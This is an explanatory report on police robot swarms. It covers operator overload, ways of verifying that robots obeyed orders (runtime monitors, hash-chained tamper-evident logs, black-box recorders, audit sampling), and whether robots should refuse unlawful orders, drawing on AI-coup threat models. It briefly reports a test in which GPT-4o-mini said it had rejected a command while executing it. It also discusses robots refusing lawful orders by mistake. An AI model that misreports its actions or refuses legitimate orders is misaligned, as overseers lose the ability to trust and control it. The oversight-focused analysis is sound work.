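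The commander in the study wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a model of the town with an icon for each vehicle. Most orders were broad, such as an instruction to survey a building, and software then chose the vehicles and planned their routes. A mission plan written beforehand could launch dozens of vehicles at once. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a program used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%) were in the overload range.

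This is an achievement, but the measurements have weaknesses. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Some of the vehicles were virtual on most shifts. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker in the headset, so they estimated visual workload with an average from a model of a different task, even though watching the swarm was probably among the most demanding parts of the job.

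Workload also varied with events. On the day important visitors came, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16.2% of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came a day later, while the mobile network kept failing. Later in that shift, some drones began falling from the sky in strong wind. The commander could not at first order the other drones of that model to return because their position data had stopped arriving.

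On another occasion, the position data fell half a minute or more behind, and the team kept sending orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. Both commanders found that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload, and one felt "red lined" when unable to rely on the software to choose. Approving force is more like choosing individual vehicles than giving a broad order, because each request concerns one robot and one person.

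OFFSET also left out the hardest part of police work, which is telling who is a threat. Coded tags on walls and boxes stood in for people, and a vehicle that read a tag could look up whether it represented an enemy or a non-combatant. The commander saw the result as an icon. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but poor pictures and a limited network made it of little use outdoors. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could add to the workload, and they expect that even a few video feeds would. An officer approving force against a crowd would have to deal with both less reliable recognition and video feeds.

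### Quiet hours and sudden jumps

The OFFSET commanders were never underloaded, according to the estimates, so their shifts provide little evidence of how officers perform when they have hardly anything to do, as would be the case on most nights of robot patrol. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, a decline in vigilance that researchers first studied with wartime radar operators in mind. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a related "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators perform worse because they are not engaged in the task or aware of its current state. An officer who has watched 30 robots walk round an empty square for three hours is poorly prepared to judge the first request for force.

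The number of robots an officer supervises can also change during a shift, for example when a colleague's control station fails and the officer takes over his robots. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes online with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy was lower when eight or more were added than when the number stayed the same.

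When the number of items people were watching fell slightly, their workload tended to stay higher than if they had watched the smaller number all along. Taking two robots away from an overloaded officer may therefore not reduce the officer's workload immediately. The effects were modest, and the researchers point out that spotting a missing dot is much simpler than supervising robots. They suggest adding robots in small steps, which a police force could do during a planned handover but not when a control station fails.

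Long shifts may add to the strain. In *From One to Many* (2024), operators became more emotionally aroused as the number of active robots and the length of the session increased. One OFFSET commander reported considerable physical fatigue near the end of shifts longer than three hours, though sitting down might have helped. Police operations at large protests often last much longer.

### One pilot, several drones

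There is less evidence about what police forces do. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reports that its SkyGuardian drones began patrols in May 2026, but does not say how many each officer supervises. Zhou and colleagues claim that their video software can let one operator supervise several robots effectively, but the professionals who tried it watched recorded patrols and did not have to control a robot at the same time.

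Civil aviation has a clearer limit, the FAA's maximum of 20 Wing delivery drones per pilot. Delivery drones follow planned routes and avoid people, but the pilot of a tear-gas drone has to keep watching a moving crowd. The tear-gas drone's neglect time is therefore close to zero, and its fan-out is close to one.

### What the remedies cost

Giving each officer fewer robots is the most reliable remedy, but it requires more trained officers. If a careful decision takes 20 seconds, one officer supervising all 30 robots would receive requests twice as fast as she could decide them. Five officers with six robots each would spend 40% of their time on requests, and the average request would wait about seven seconds.

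If robots need approval only to use force, the officer is not interrupted each time one turns a corner. This rule would not lengthen the ten seconds in the example, because all of those requests already concern force. It also lets a row of heavy robots press forward without anyone's approval, although people at the front of a dense crowd may feel that as force.

The OFFSET teams relied heavily on grouping robots under one order, which works well for movement. An officer can tell ten robots to fall back to the kerb as quickly as she can tell one, but a mistake in the order moves all ten. Grouping is dangerous for force, because an officer who approves firing ten nets with one click may have looked at only one of the ten people.

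A second officer could handle approvals while the first supervises movement. This helps if one person had been doing both jobs, but the approving officer still has ten seconds per request. On the last OFFSET shift, two commanders shared one swarm and split the town into east and west. The commander the researchers monitored was never overloaded and felt that the workload had fallen. The other felt that it had risen, because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. A crowd moving across the boundary between two officers' areas would repeatedly create the same problem.

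Robots could also pause automatically when requests pile up. *Reverse to Advance* proposes queueing the alerts and stopping only the robot that is waiting, though it did not measure the benefit. Stopping is safe for a robot handling test tubes, but a police robot that stops in a gap may block people's way out. It would be safer to pause only the robot's weapon, so that it can still move aside, and to cancel any request that nobody answers within, say, 15 seconds. However, the robot might then fail to stop a real attack, and protesters who understood the rule could provoke many robots at once to fill the queue.

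### Do robots multiply police strength?

Taranta and colleagues write that a swarm lets one soldier control 150 or more machines instead of one, and may make a mission several orders of magnitude more effective. The idea appeals to police forces for good reason, since Zhou and colleagues describe American public safety agencies as understaffed and cite an injury rate more than four times that of the average occupation. But if 150 robots each requested approval to use force once every five minutes, the officer would have two seconds per decision.

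One officer could more plausibly supervise several robots when they are used for watching and warning, because mistakes do less harm and nobody has to approve each action. Even for these tasks, robots need more staff than the person at the controls. At Fort Campbell, other team members watched for safety hazards and changed the batteries of drones that flew for only 10 to 20 minutes at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that the New York Police Department retired its K5 patrol robot after two months of use because of its limited effectiveness and the burden it imposed.

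A police department has to have enough officers to supervise the robots' use of force during the worst ten minutes of the night. One officer may be enough for 30 robots while the square is quiet. When people start throwing bottles, four more have to be at their desks within seconds, already briefed on the order and familiar with the square. Those four would have to be on duty all evening, with little to do for most of it, and the commander could not send them out to the street.

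## How can a commander check that the robots complied?

A commander checking whether a robot kept to its orders will usually look first at the data it sends back, but a fault that makes the robot break an order can also make it report that it obeyed. In the Fraunhofer tests, for example, GPT-4o-mini reported that it had rejected a command while carrying it out at full speed. Investigators face a similar problem when a police officer is accused of hitting someone. They can't rely on the officer's statement alone, so they look for witnesses and CCTV. A check on a robot is likewise more reliable if it does not depend on the robot's own sensors, software and radio link, or on the people who would be blamed for a breach.

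### Checks during the operation

The commander can make the first check when giving the order, by having the robot repeat it back so that any mistake can be corrected, as in air traffic control. A bare acknowledgement shows only that a message reached the robot. The most useful read-back is a map of the robot's stored task, marked with the line, the gap and the launcher setting, because the commander can then see if the gap opens onto the wrong street. A read-back written by a language model is weaker evidence, since the model produces its words and its motor commands separately and the two may not match. A read-back also can't reveal a breach that happens after the robot starts work.

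Once the robot is working, it can send its position, its speed and whether its launcher is locked. These readings can show that the robot has left its place or that someone has unlocked the launcher too early. They don't describe the people around the robot, and they may be old. In the OFFSET exercise, position data at one point fell half a minute or more behind. A robot at AnBot's top speed covers 150 metres in half a minute, so the screen should show the age of every reading. The source of a reading also matters, because a switch on the launcher's bolt shows whether the bolt is closed, whereas the software may record only that it sent a command to close it.

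A geofence is a boundary on the map that the robot's software prevents it from crossing. It does not limit what the robot does inside the boundary. It also relies on the robot's estimate of its position. If that estimate is off by five metres, the robot can be standing in a side street while the screen shows it inside the boundary.

A runtime monitor is separate software that checks the robot's actions against fixed rules as it operates, and raises an alarm or stops the robot when it breaks one. Benjumea and colleagues built one to supervise their nuclear inspection robot. A monitor can catch a robot moving too fast near people, or a launcher opening without approval, within a fraction of a second, even when the radio link is down. It misses breaches of any rule that nobody wrote into it. If it shares a camera with the main software, it also misses anything the camera fails to show.

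*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing the rules between the machine and a central computer, using a fictional search-and-rescue drone as an example. The drone receives some of the rules in its approved mission plan before launch. When it reconnects after a flight, it returns a record of its results, and the central computer checks that record against the other rules. Police could use the central check for rules that no single robot can test, such as "one exit must always be open". However, if the check happens only after the robot reconnects, it will be too late to help anyone stuck at the exit.

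Officers on the street, fixed cameras and a second drone can be used to check compliance with the whole order, including the parts that engineers could not turn into numbers, but the people watching need to know what the order was. An officer who has not heard that people may leave by the east gate will see nothing wrong with a robot standing in it. Observers also can't see that a launcher is unlocked until it fires, and they can't watch everything. For example, a drone that watches 30 robots in turn for 20 seconds each returns to each robot every ten minutes, so it has only about a 13% chance of seeing any part of a one-minute breach.

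The second drone should come from a different maker, or at least run different software, or it may make the same mistake as the robots it is watching. Du Bo's plan has no officers in the square, so unless the off-site supervisors had other cameras, everything they saw would come from the system they were supposed to be checking.

### A robot in the right place that blocks the way out

Suppose a robot dog has orders to guard the south side of a square, keep its launcher locked and let people leave. Officers have drawn its permitted area as a rectangle ten metres by five. Workmen have since put up a temporary fence, and the only way out is now a gate 1.5 metres wide inside that rectangle. The robot is about 1.2 metres long, the size of the Digidog described in the New York Police Department's policy document *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026). It turns sideways in the gate to avoid someone,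 and people close in around it. A safety rule then forbids it to move while anyone is within half a metre.

| Check | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Read-back | The order is correct |
| Position | Inside the permitted area |
| Speed | Zero, as the safety rule requires |
| Launcher | Locked |
| Runtime monitor | No rule broken |
| Officer outside the gate | Nobody has come out for two minutes |

The robot is breaking the order even though all its readings are accurate. The monitor's safety rule contributes to the breach by stopping the robot from moving out of the way.

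A fixed camera that counts people coming through the gate would reveal the problem without any data from the robot. If the count falls from 40 a minute to zero while the square is still full, something is probably wrong. But people may have decided to stay, so the drop should prompt somebody to look. When planning the operation, the commander could write down what she would expect to see on the street if the robots were obeying each part of her order. For "let people leave", she could use the count at the gate.

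### A log that reveals later changes

After the operation, investigators need a record that nobody has altered. Engineers can build one by linking the entries together with digital fingerprints. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on records for AI software, the idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. It works as follows:

1. The recorder writes an entry containing a number, the time, the event and the fingerprint of the previous entry.
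2. It runs the whole entry through a hash function, a formula that turns data of any length into a short string. This string is the entry's fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different one.
3. It copies the fingerprint into the next entry.
4. Every minute or so, it sends the newest fingerprint to an outside body.
5. To check the log, an investigator recalculates all the fingerprints and compares the results with the outside body's copies.

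In symbols, if *eᵢ* is event number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint is *hᵢ* = *H*(*i*, *eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*).

Suppose entry 812 records that a robot fired a net at 21:14:07, and somebody changes this to "launcher test". The fingerprint of the altered entry no longer matches the copy in entry 813. The forger can recalculate entry 813 and all the later ones, but the final fingerprint will then differ from the one that the outside body received at 21:15.

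In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) tested a log of this kind on 103 recordings of a simulated humanoid robot. The software detected all 412 errors that Li had introduced, and the fingerprints added under 2% to storage. Li calls the log "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof", because an attacker who can replace both the log and every outside copy of the fingerprints can build a false chain that passes the check. The prototype was also slow, rechecking the entire log before adding each entry and taking 52 seconds to write 500 entries.

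*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) shows that this slowness is avoidable. It describes a recorder for software agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on computers. The recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. At that size, a police robot that wrote ten entries a second for eight hours would need about 147 megabytes of storage, not counting video.

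Their recorder also keeps much more than a list of events. Applied to a net launcher, an entry would state the following:

- what the robot's software proposed to do
- which rules the proposal passed or failed
- who approved it, when, and what the approval screen showed
- what command went to the launcher, and what happened
- which software version and which inputs the robot was using
- who had delegated the task to the robot.

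Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver's cryptographic signature cover the specific action, so that one person's general permission cannot later be treated as approval of 20 separate shots.

Specialists disagree about whether to log the software's reasoning too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording it, including plans the software rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, partly because it varies between model versions and model providers may forbid customers to log it. A police robot's reasoning seems worth logging where the provider's contract allows, since a rejected plan to wait for an officer could matter to an inquiry. But investigators should compare the logged reasoning with what the robot did rather than assume it is accurate.

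Checking a fingerprinted log also can't reveal events that a faulty sensor or a deliberate bypass kept from reaching the recorder. If attackers take over the robot, everything it records from then on may be false, although they can't change earlier entries unnoticed. Investigators therefore need at least one count from outside the log. For example, if a robot left the station with six nets and came back with two, the log should contain four shots.

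### Clocks and custody

The fingerprints fix the order of entries in one robot's log, but comparing that log with another requires accurate clocks. Suppose a commander's order to hold fire reaches a robot at 21:14:05, and the robot fires at 21:14:07. If the robot's clock is three seconds slow, its log records the shot at 21:14:04, and the breach looks like a shot fired before the order arrived. Police can set all the clocks from one source before the operation, compare them afterwards and log any difference. The robot should also record when each order arrived, because a congested network can delay a message by several seconds.

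The police unit should not be the only holder of the records. An inspectorate or a court could receive the fingerprints without seeing anything else. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so it would get through even a very poor connection. If the link fails for five minutes, somebody could rewrite the entries from those five minutes before the next fingerprint goes out, so the log should mark the gap. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. *NovaFabric* guards against this by having several independent witnesses sign the same fingerprint.

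Bindschaedler and colleagues store the fingerprints on a public blockchain, at a cost of about $2.30 per 100,000 entries, for disputes where the two sides have not agreed on anyone to trust. But a fingerprint can't help an injured protester if the police have lost or withheld the matching log, so the outside body also needs a full copy. Encrypting each entry in that copy with a separate key would let an investigator open three entries out of a thousand without reading about everyone else in the square.

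The NYPD, by contrast, keeps no video, sound or sensor data from its robots, though they may be able to record it. The department logs only the date, time, place, purpose, operator and authorising officer of each deployment, and outside bodies have no direct access to the robots' data. Its policy bans weapons on the robots and their use for crowd control, so there is less to investigate. The policy also presents the lack of recordings as a safeguard, and there is a good argument for this, because footage of a protest is also a record of who attended. However, an investigator looking into a disputed shove would have no robot data to examine. A log of orders, movements and launcher states would preserve much of the evidence about compliance without recording faces, though it could not show what the person in front of the robot was doing.

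These records are also the best way to establish whether a human made the decision, since a video of a net being fired looks the same either way. Arms control researchers face the same problem. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) listed factors that determine what checks a treaty needs, including the difficulty of telling banned systems from permitted ones. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) argued that secure records can help prove that a person controlled an attack by an armed uncrewed vehicle. The records would not prove that the person exercised judgement. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about the EU's AI Act, which requires both logs and human oversight for high-risk systems but treats them as separate duties.

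### The ethical black box

The best-known proposal for a robot recorder comes from Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), they argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Each record gives the robot's clock time separately from the recorder's, which would expose the three-second error in the hold-fire example. It can also include camera frames, the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, and the target and actual positions of its motors.

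The two motor readings could help settle whether Fuxi's operator or its balance software caused a shove. If the log recorded the operator's movement, the command to the motor and the motor's actual movement, an investigator could see at which step a gentle push became a hard one. But the draft makes the motor readings optional, and the manufacturer would have to add a field for the operator's movement.

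The draft is for robots that deal with people in everyday settings, and two of its features do not suit a riot. First, the recorder overwrites its oldest records when its memory is full. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders as little as 30 seconds. A police robot that kept only 30 seconds would lose the evidence of a wrongful shot before anyone could collect it. Second, each record ends in a checksum, which reveals accidental damage but not forgery, because a forger can calculate a new one.

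*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a February 2024 test of a black box, in which volunteers acted out two incidents in a warehouse. A worker wearing a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that strengthens his arms, got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell and said that the worker had pushed him. Later, a box fell on the worker while he was lifting it. Two investigators who had not seen the incidents interviewed the volunteers and read the black box's log, which held 12 readings for each second of operation.

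The log showed that the box fell when the exoskeleton lost power, as the organisers had planned, because all the readings dropped to zero at that moment. It showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but the muscle sensor readings were missing because of an unplanned fault, and the investigators could not say with confidence whether the man had been pushed or had tripped. A complaint against a police robot could easily depend on the same question. Readings taken once a second might also miss a push that lasts half a second.

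The investigators later thought they should have read the log before the interviews, so that they could ask better questions. But they warned that data logs can be persuasive and misleading, since they record only part of what happened. They also found that a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder was not working, and recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working. This was one small exercise with volunteers. Because the project's investigations combine the log with testimony, it also ran online role-play interviews, reported in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, to study what people remember after coming upon the scene of a robot accident.

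### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, has a standard for how much an autonomous system must disclose, and to whom. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft, and Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, published the final version in March 2022. The draft grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. In its levels for accident investigators, each level includes the ones before it:

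| Level | What the robot's maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

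A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. For users, level 1 is a manual, so a police robot with a good manual and no recorder could comply. The drafters say that calling a system "compliant" without giving its levels would be misleading. A force that buys armed robots should ask for level 5 for accident investigators, because the investigators of the warehouse accident had trouble reading the log. None of these levels, as the draft summarises them, requires fingerprints or outside custody, so the contract would have to add both.

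### What happened to body-camera footage in Chicago

Police body cameras provide the closest real experience with such records in mass disorder. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Report on Chicago’s Response to George Floyd Protests and Unrest* (2021) covered 29 May to 7 June 2020. Only one in five arrest reports cited body-camera video, and the cameras caught fewer than half of the uses of force, according to Alabama Public Radio (2021).

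Some officers had cameras but did not wear them or switch them on. PBS's *Report slams Chicago response to unrest after Floyd's death* also reports evidence that officers covered their badge numbers and nameplates. The department itself sent out large numbers of officers without cameras, as Block Club Chicago (2021) reports, and it had no authoritative record of the force they used. The inspector general warned that the missing reports and videos might prevent some prosecutions and make it harder to hold officers accountable.

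Robots could keep better records than officers in some ways. A recorder can start whenever the robot does, and engineers can lock the launcher unless the recorder is sending a regular signal that it is working. The force would also have a list of every shot without relying on tired officers to fill in forms. But none of this helps if a department buys robots without recorders, lets new recordings overwrite old ones or decides to keep nothing. Robots borrowed from another force in an emergency might also have no compatible recorder, much as Chicago's extra officers had no cameras.

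Footage is also unlikely to be missing at random. Cameras break or lose their view when people are fighting around them, and anyone who wants to hide a breach has a reason to turn a camera off. If robots recorded 90% of a night's actions and all of those were within orders, any breaches would be in the other 10%.

### How many actions should an auditor check?

Thirty robots that film for eight hours produce 240 hours of video, which software can help to search. A tool that Zhou and colleagues built for police scored 15% better than Google's Gemini 2.0 overall, and 23% better at night, on a measure that combines missed events and false alarms. It looks for 38 kinds of event, such as public disturbances and suspicious behaviour, so police would have to adapt it to look for misconduct by their own robots. It would probably still miss breaches that nobody had thought of. Auditing a random sample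 of the robots' actions can find such breaches, because the auditor compares each selected action with the order.

Suppose robots recorded 1,000 actions in a night, and 50 of them (5%) broke orders. The chance that one randomly chosen action followed orders is 0.95, so the chance that 59 all did is about 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor who checks 59 randomly chosen actions therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If she finds none, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 50 actions broke orders, but there may still have been some breaches.

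The same sample is poor at finding rare breaches:

| Breaches in 1,000 actions | Chance that a sample of 59 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 95% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 1 | 6% |

The auditor would have to check about 450 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five breaches. It makes more sense to review every use of force, every blocked exit and every gap in the log, and to sample the thousands of ordinary movements.

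The sample also works only if the auditor recognises breaches. If she spots four out of five, her chance of finding at least one in the first example falls from 95% to about 91%, and she would have to check 74 actions to bring it back to 95%. Somebody outside the unit should choose the sample after the log is sealed. Otherwise, officers who know which actions the auditor will check can prepare explanations for those and ignore the rest.

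### Lawful orders and necessary force

Robots can comply fully with an order that is unlawful or leads to unnecessary force. Suppose a commander orders them to net anyone who crosses a painted line, and they net 14 people who cross it, each time with a signed approval. An audit of the log would find full compliance. But if the line ran across the only route to the railway station, the order may have been unlawful and all 14 uses of the net unnecessary.

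The log can supply some of the facts for deciding this, such as whether the robot gave a warning, how far away the person was and how long the operator looked at the video. It cannot show what the person would have done if the robot had not fired. Investigators will also need to know why the commander set the limit where she did, so the outside body should hold her command log with the robots' records.

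## Should a police robot ever refuse an order?

Police officers ordered to net everyone who crossed the line to the station could object, stall or refuse, but robots that complied perfectly would fire all 14 nets. Reliable obedience can therefore be dangerous, because the better robots become at carrying out orders, the more depends on whether those orders are lawful.

Under principle 25 of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), governments should not punish officers who, in keeping with the principles, refuse an order to use force or report colleagues who use it. Principle 26 comes close to making refusal a duty, because an officer who kills or seriously injures someone cannot plead obedience if she knew the order was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable opportunity to refuse it. The superior who gave the order is also responsible.

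These principles assume that a person decides whether to carry out an order to use force. An operator who approves each shot can still refuse, but if software releases the net, the commander who gave the order may be the last person who could have refused.

The South China Morning Post noted in 2016 that human officers, unlike AnBot, might refuse orders if they felt conflicted. Xiao Xiangjiang, who led the AnBot project, presented the difference as an advantage, because robots "don't feel tired and they don't know fear". The article also cites a survey of more than 320 people who helped put down the 2009 riots in Urumqi, which found serious trauma among them. Sparing officers such experiences is a benefit, but the distress that harms them may also lead some to refuse orders.

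### Refusals that decided an uprising

The best-known evidence on refusal comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aims within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result. By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

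Chenoweth and Stephan also recorded whether the security forces had defected, which they defined as a large-scale breakdown in carrying out the government's orders, not just a few desertions. Using regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, they found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when the security forces defected. Large nonviolent campaigns were the most likely to lead to such defections.

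One of their detailed cases is the Philippines. On 22 February 1986, two weeks after a fraudulent election, Defence Minister Juan Ponce Enrile and General Fidel Ramos broke with President Ferdinand Marcos and barricaded themselves in two military camps in Manila. Cardinal Jaime Sin asked people over the radio to protect them, and a huge crowd filled the avenue between the camps. The next day, marines in armoured vehicles drove towards the rebels, but people sat and knelt in the road. The marines threatened to fire and then turned back.

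On 24 February, helicopter crews sent against the rebels landed in their camp and joined them. A marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, had guns trained on the camp and orders to fire, but he stalled, at one point replying that he was still looking for maps. Marcos fled the country the next day. Stalling spared Balbas from having to refuse outright, but a robot with a clear order and a working launcher wouldn't stall.

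It is harder to show that defection causes campaigns to succeed. Soldiers may abandon a government because they expect it to fall, in which case defection is partly a result of the campaign's success. In Manila the mutiny began before the crowd arrived, some of the rebel officers had already been plotting a coup, and the United States was withdrawing its support from Marcos. The dataset may also miss protests that the police crushed before they grew into campaigns. Alexei Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that the dataset omits many campaigns and counts some as nonviolent even though protesters rioted.

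A single refusal may also achieve nothing. In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers led his troops into the city. Refusal seems to matter most when it spreads faster than a government can replace those who refuse.

### If machines replace the people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this check. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, but would need far fewer of them if loyal machines could do their work. The machines wouldn't have to replace a whole army, because coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

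O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Law-Following AI*. They describe a varied and imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny, and add that people in the wider economy can also resist by refusing to work.

On present evidence, the robots need quite a lot of people to keep them going, contrary to what the argument assumes. With one officer for every six robots, as in the earlier example, 300 robots would need 50 officers to approve their use of force. Somebody also has to change the batteries, reload the nets, repair broken legs and run the radio network. In the same South China Morning Post article, the computer scientist Shi Zhongzhi said that security robots would not function properly without guidance from a human master.

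However, robots that fired without approval would need few officers, and AnBot could already recharge itself. The remaining workers would also have less chance to refuse in time. A technician who charges batteries in a depot may never see the crowd, and if she walks out at noon, the charged robots can keep working into the evening. If a supplier withholds spare parts, the effect may take weeks. Network staff are in a stronger position because they can cut the link to every robot at once, but what the robots do next depends on how they have been set to behave when they lose the link.

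Suppose 5% of people would refuse to use force on a peaceful crowd. Among 1,000 riot police, about 50 would refuse, and their colleagues would see them do it. Among 20 robot operators, there is a 36% chance that nobody would refuse (0.95²⁰). If one did, the commander could replace them within minutes. A leader can also choose 20 operators more carefully than 1,000 officers.

A comment under *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the Forethought report, points out that the leader would also have to trust the AI, because he could not easily use people to control it at the same time. This might deter a careful leader but not a reckless one. Over the next few years, robots are therefore more likely to reduce the number of people who can refuse an order than to replace them all. Those who remain will be easier for the leader to select and will work further from the street.

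### Ways to build in a refusal

One early answer was the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed for military robots in the late 2000s. He named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the speed within limits. It sat between the software that proposed a lethal action and the weapon, and applied two tests:

*permit* ↔ (no prohibition broken) and (at least one obligation calls for the action).

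In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because the site was protected. An operator could override a refusal but had to accept responsibility for doing so.

An ethical governor on a police robot would have the same limits as the approval gate described earlier. It could enforce a ban on gas near an underpass but could not decide whether force was necessary. A government that wanted to use gas there could also order its engineers to delete the rule.

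In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose software that reads and applies ordinary laws. They distinguish two kinds of loyal AI agent. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever this serves the person giving the orders, while a law-following agent serves that person but refuses to act illegally. They answer critics who say that duties are for people, not tools, by arguing that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They would give AI agents legal duties without rights, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls their central innovation.

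The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risks, and it treats core criminal and constitutional law as much more important than minor rules. They make their strongest case for agents that exercise government power, because immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits. Anyone who wants to deploy an agent in such a role would first have to show that it follows the law. They write mainly about software that works at a computer, although they mention agents that steer military drones or give orders to police.

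An AI that reasons well about the law still has to decide whose interpretation to follow. If it relies on its own, it may reach eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but courts never consider many of the rules that bind a government. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether an American president could impose an interpretation on every AI agent in the executive branch. A single judge's ruling might change how all of those agents behave, so the article suggests that a randomly chosen panel decide instead.

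The most serious gap is in autocracies, where software that rigorously follows repressive laws could become a powerful tool of repression. If a Chinese court or ministry had banned the gathering in Du Bo's scenario, a law-following robot might have no reason to refuse an order to break it up.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its language model, Claude. The constitution notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people to cooperate. It asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold the power to account, and whether the action is open or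 concealed.

This goes beyond current law, so it could apply when a government has rewritten the law to suit itself. But a coup can consist of hundreds of orders that each look like ordinary policing, and a model controlling one robot may receive only the order "clear Station Square". Training a model on a constitution also gives less assurance than a physical lock on a launcher. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones. A police force could also buy a robot that runs another company's model, or no language model at all.

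The fourth design leaves the judgment to people. Nuclear forces have long required two people to act together to launch a weapon. Police could likewise keep every launcher locked until two of three officials (for example, the gold commander, a magistrate and a government lawyer) had signed the order electronically. They would sign once to allow force at a particular assembly, and an operator would still approve each shot.

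Suppose each of three officials would wrongly approve an unlawful order 20% of the time. Two or more would approve it 10.4% of the time, and all three would approve it 0.8% of the time. Requiring all three signatures is therefore much safer against unlawful orders, but if each official is reachable in time on 90% of occasions, all three are reachable on only 73%, compared with 97% for at least two. These figures assume the officials are independent. If one leader appointed all three for their loyalty, the chance of approval could be close to that of a single official, or higher.

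### The case for obedience

One strong argument for robots that simply do what an accountable commander orders is that the power to refuse can frustrate a lawful government as well as a tyrant. In September 1957, Governor Orval Faubus used the Arkansas National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent in the army, and guardsmen from the same force then helped protect the students. Some guardsmen may have disliked their new orders, but the students were safer because the guardsmen obeyed.

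Robots would also make legal mistakes. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules correctly in 82.2% of cases. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than the much older GPT-3.5, and they expect further progress. But such tests supply the facts in writing, whereas a police robot has to establish from its cameras whether a crowd is violent before it can apply any law.

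Even with a low error rate, most of a robot's refusals could be mistaken. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the software refuses 95% of unlawful orders but also 2% of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it would refuse about one unlawful order and 20 lawful ones. If a government routinely gave unlawful orders, most refusals would be correct, but that government would also be the least likely to buy robots that can refuse or to leave the feature switched on.

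Mistaken refusals can hurt people. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers who rely on it. Similarly, a police robot might refuse an order to step in while a crowd beats someone. Refusals could also be unfair. If the software had learned that men commit more violent crime than women, it might refuse an order from a male commander that it would accept from a female one.

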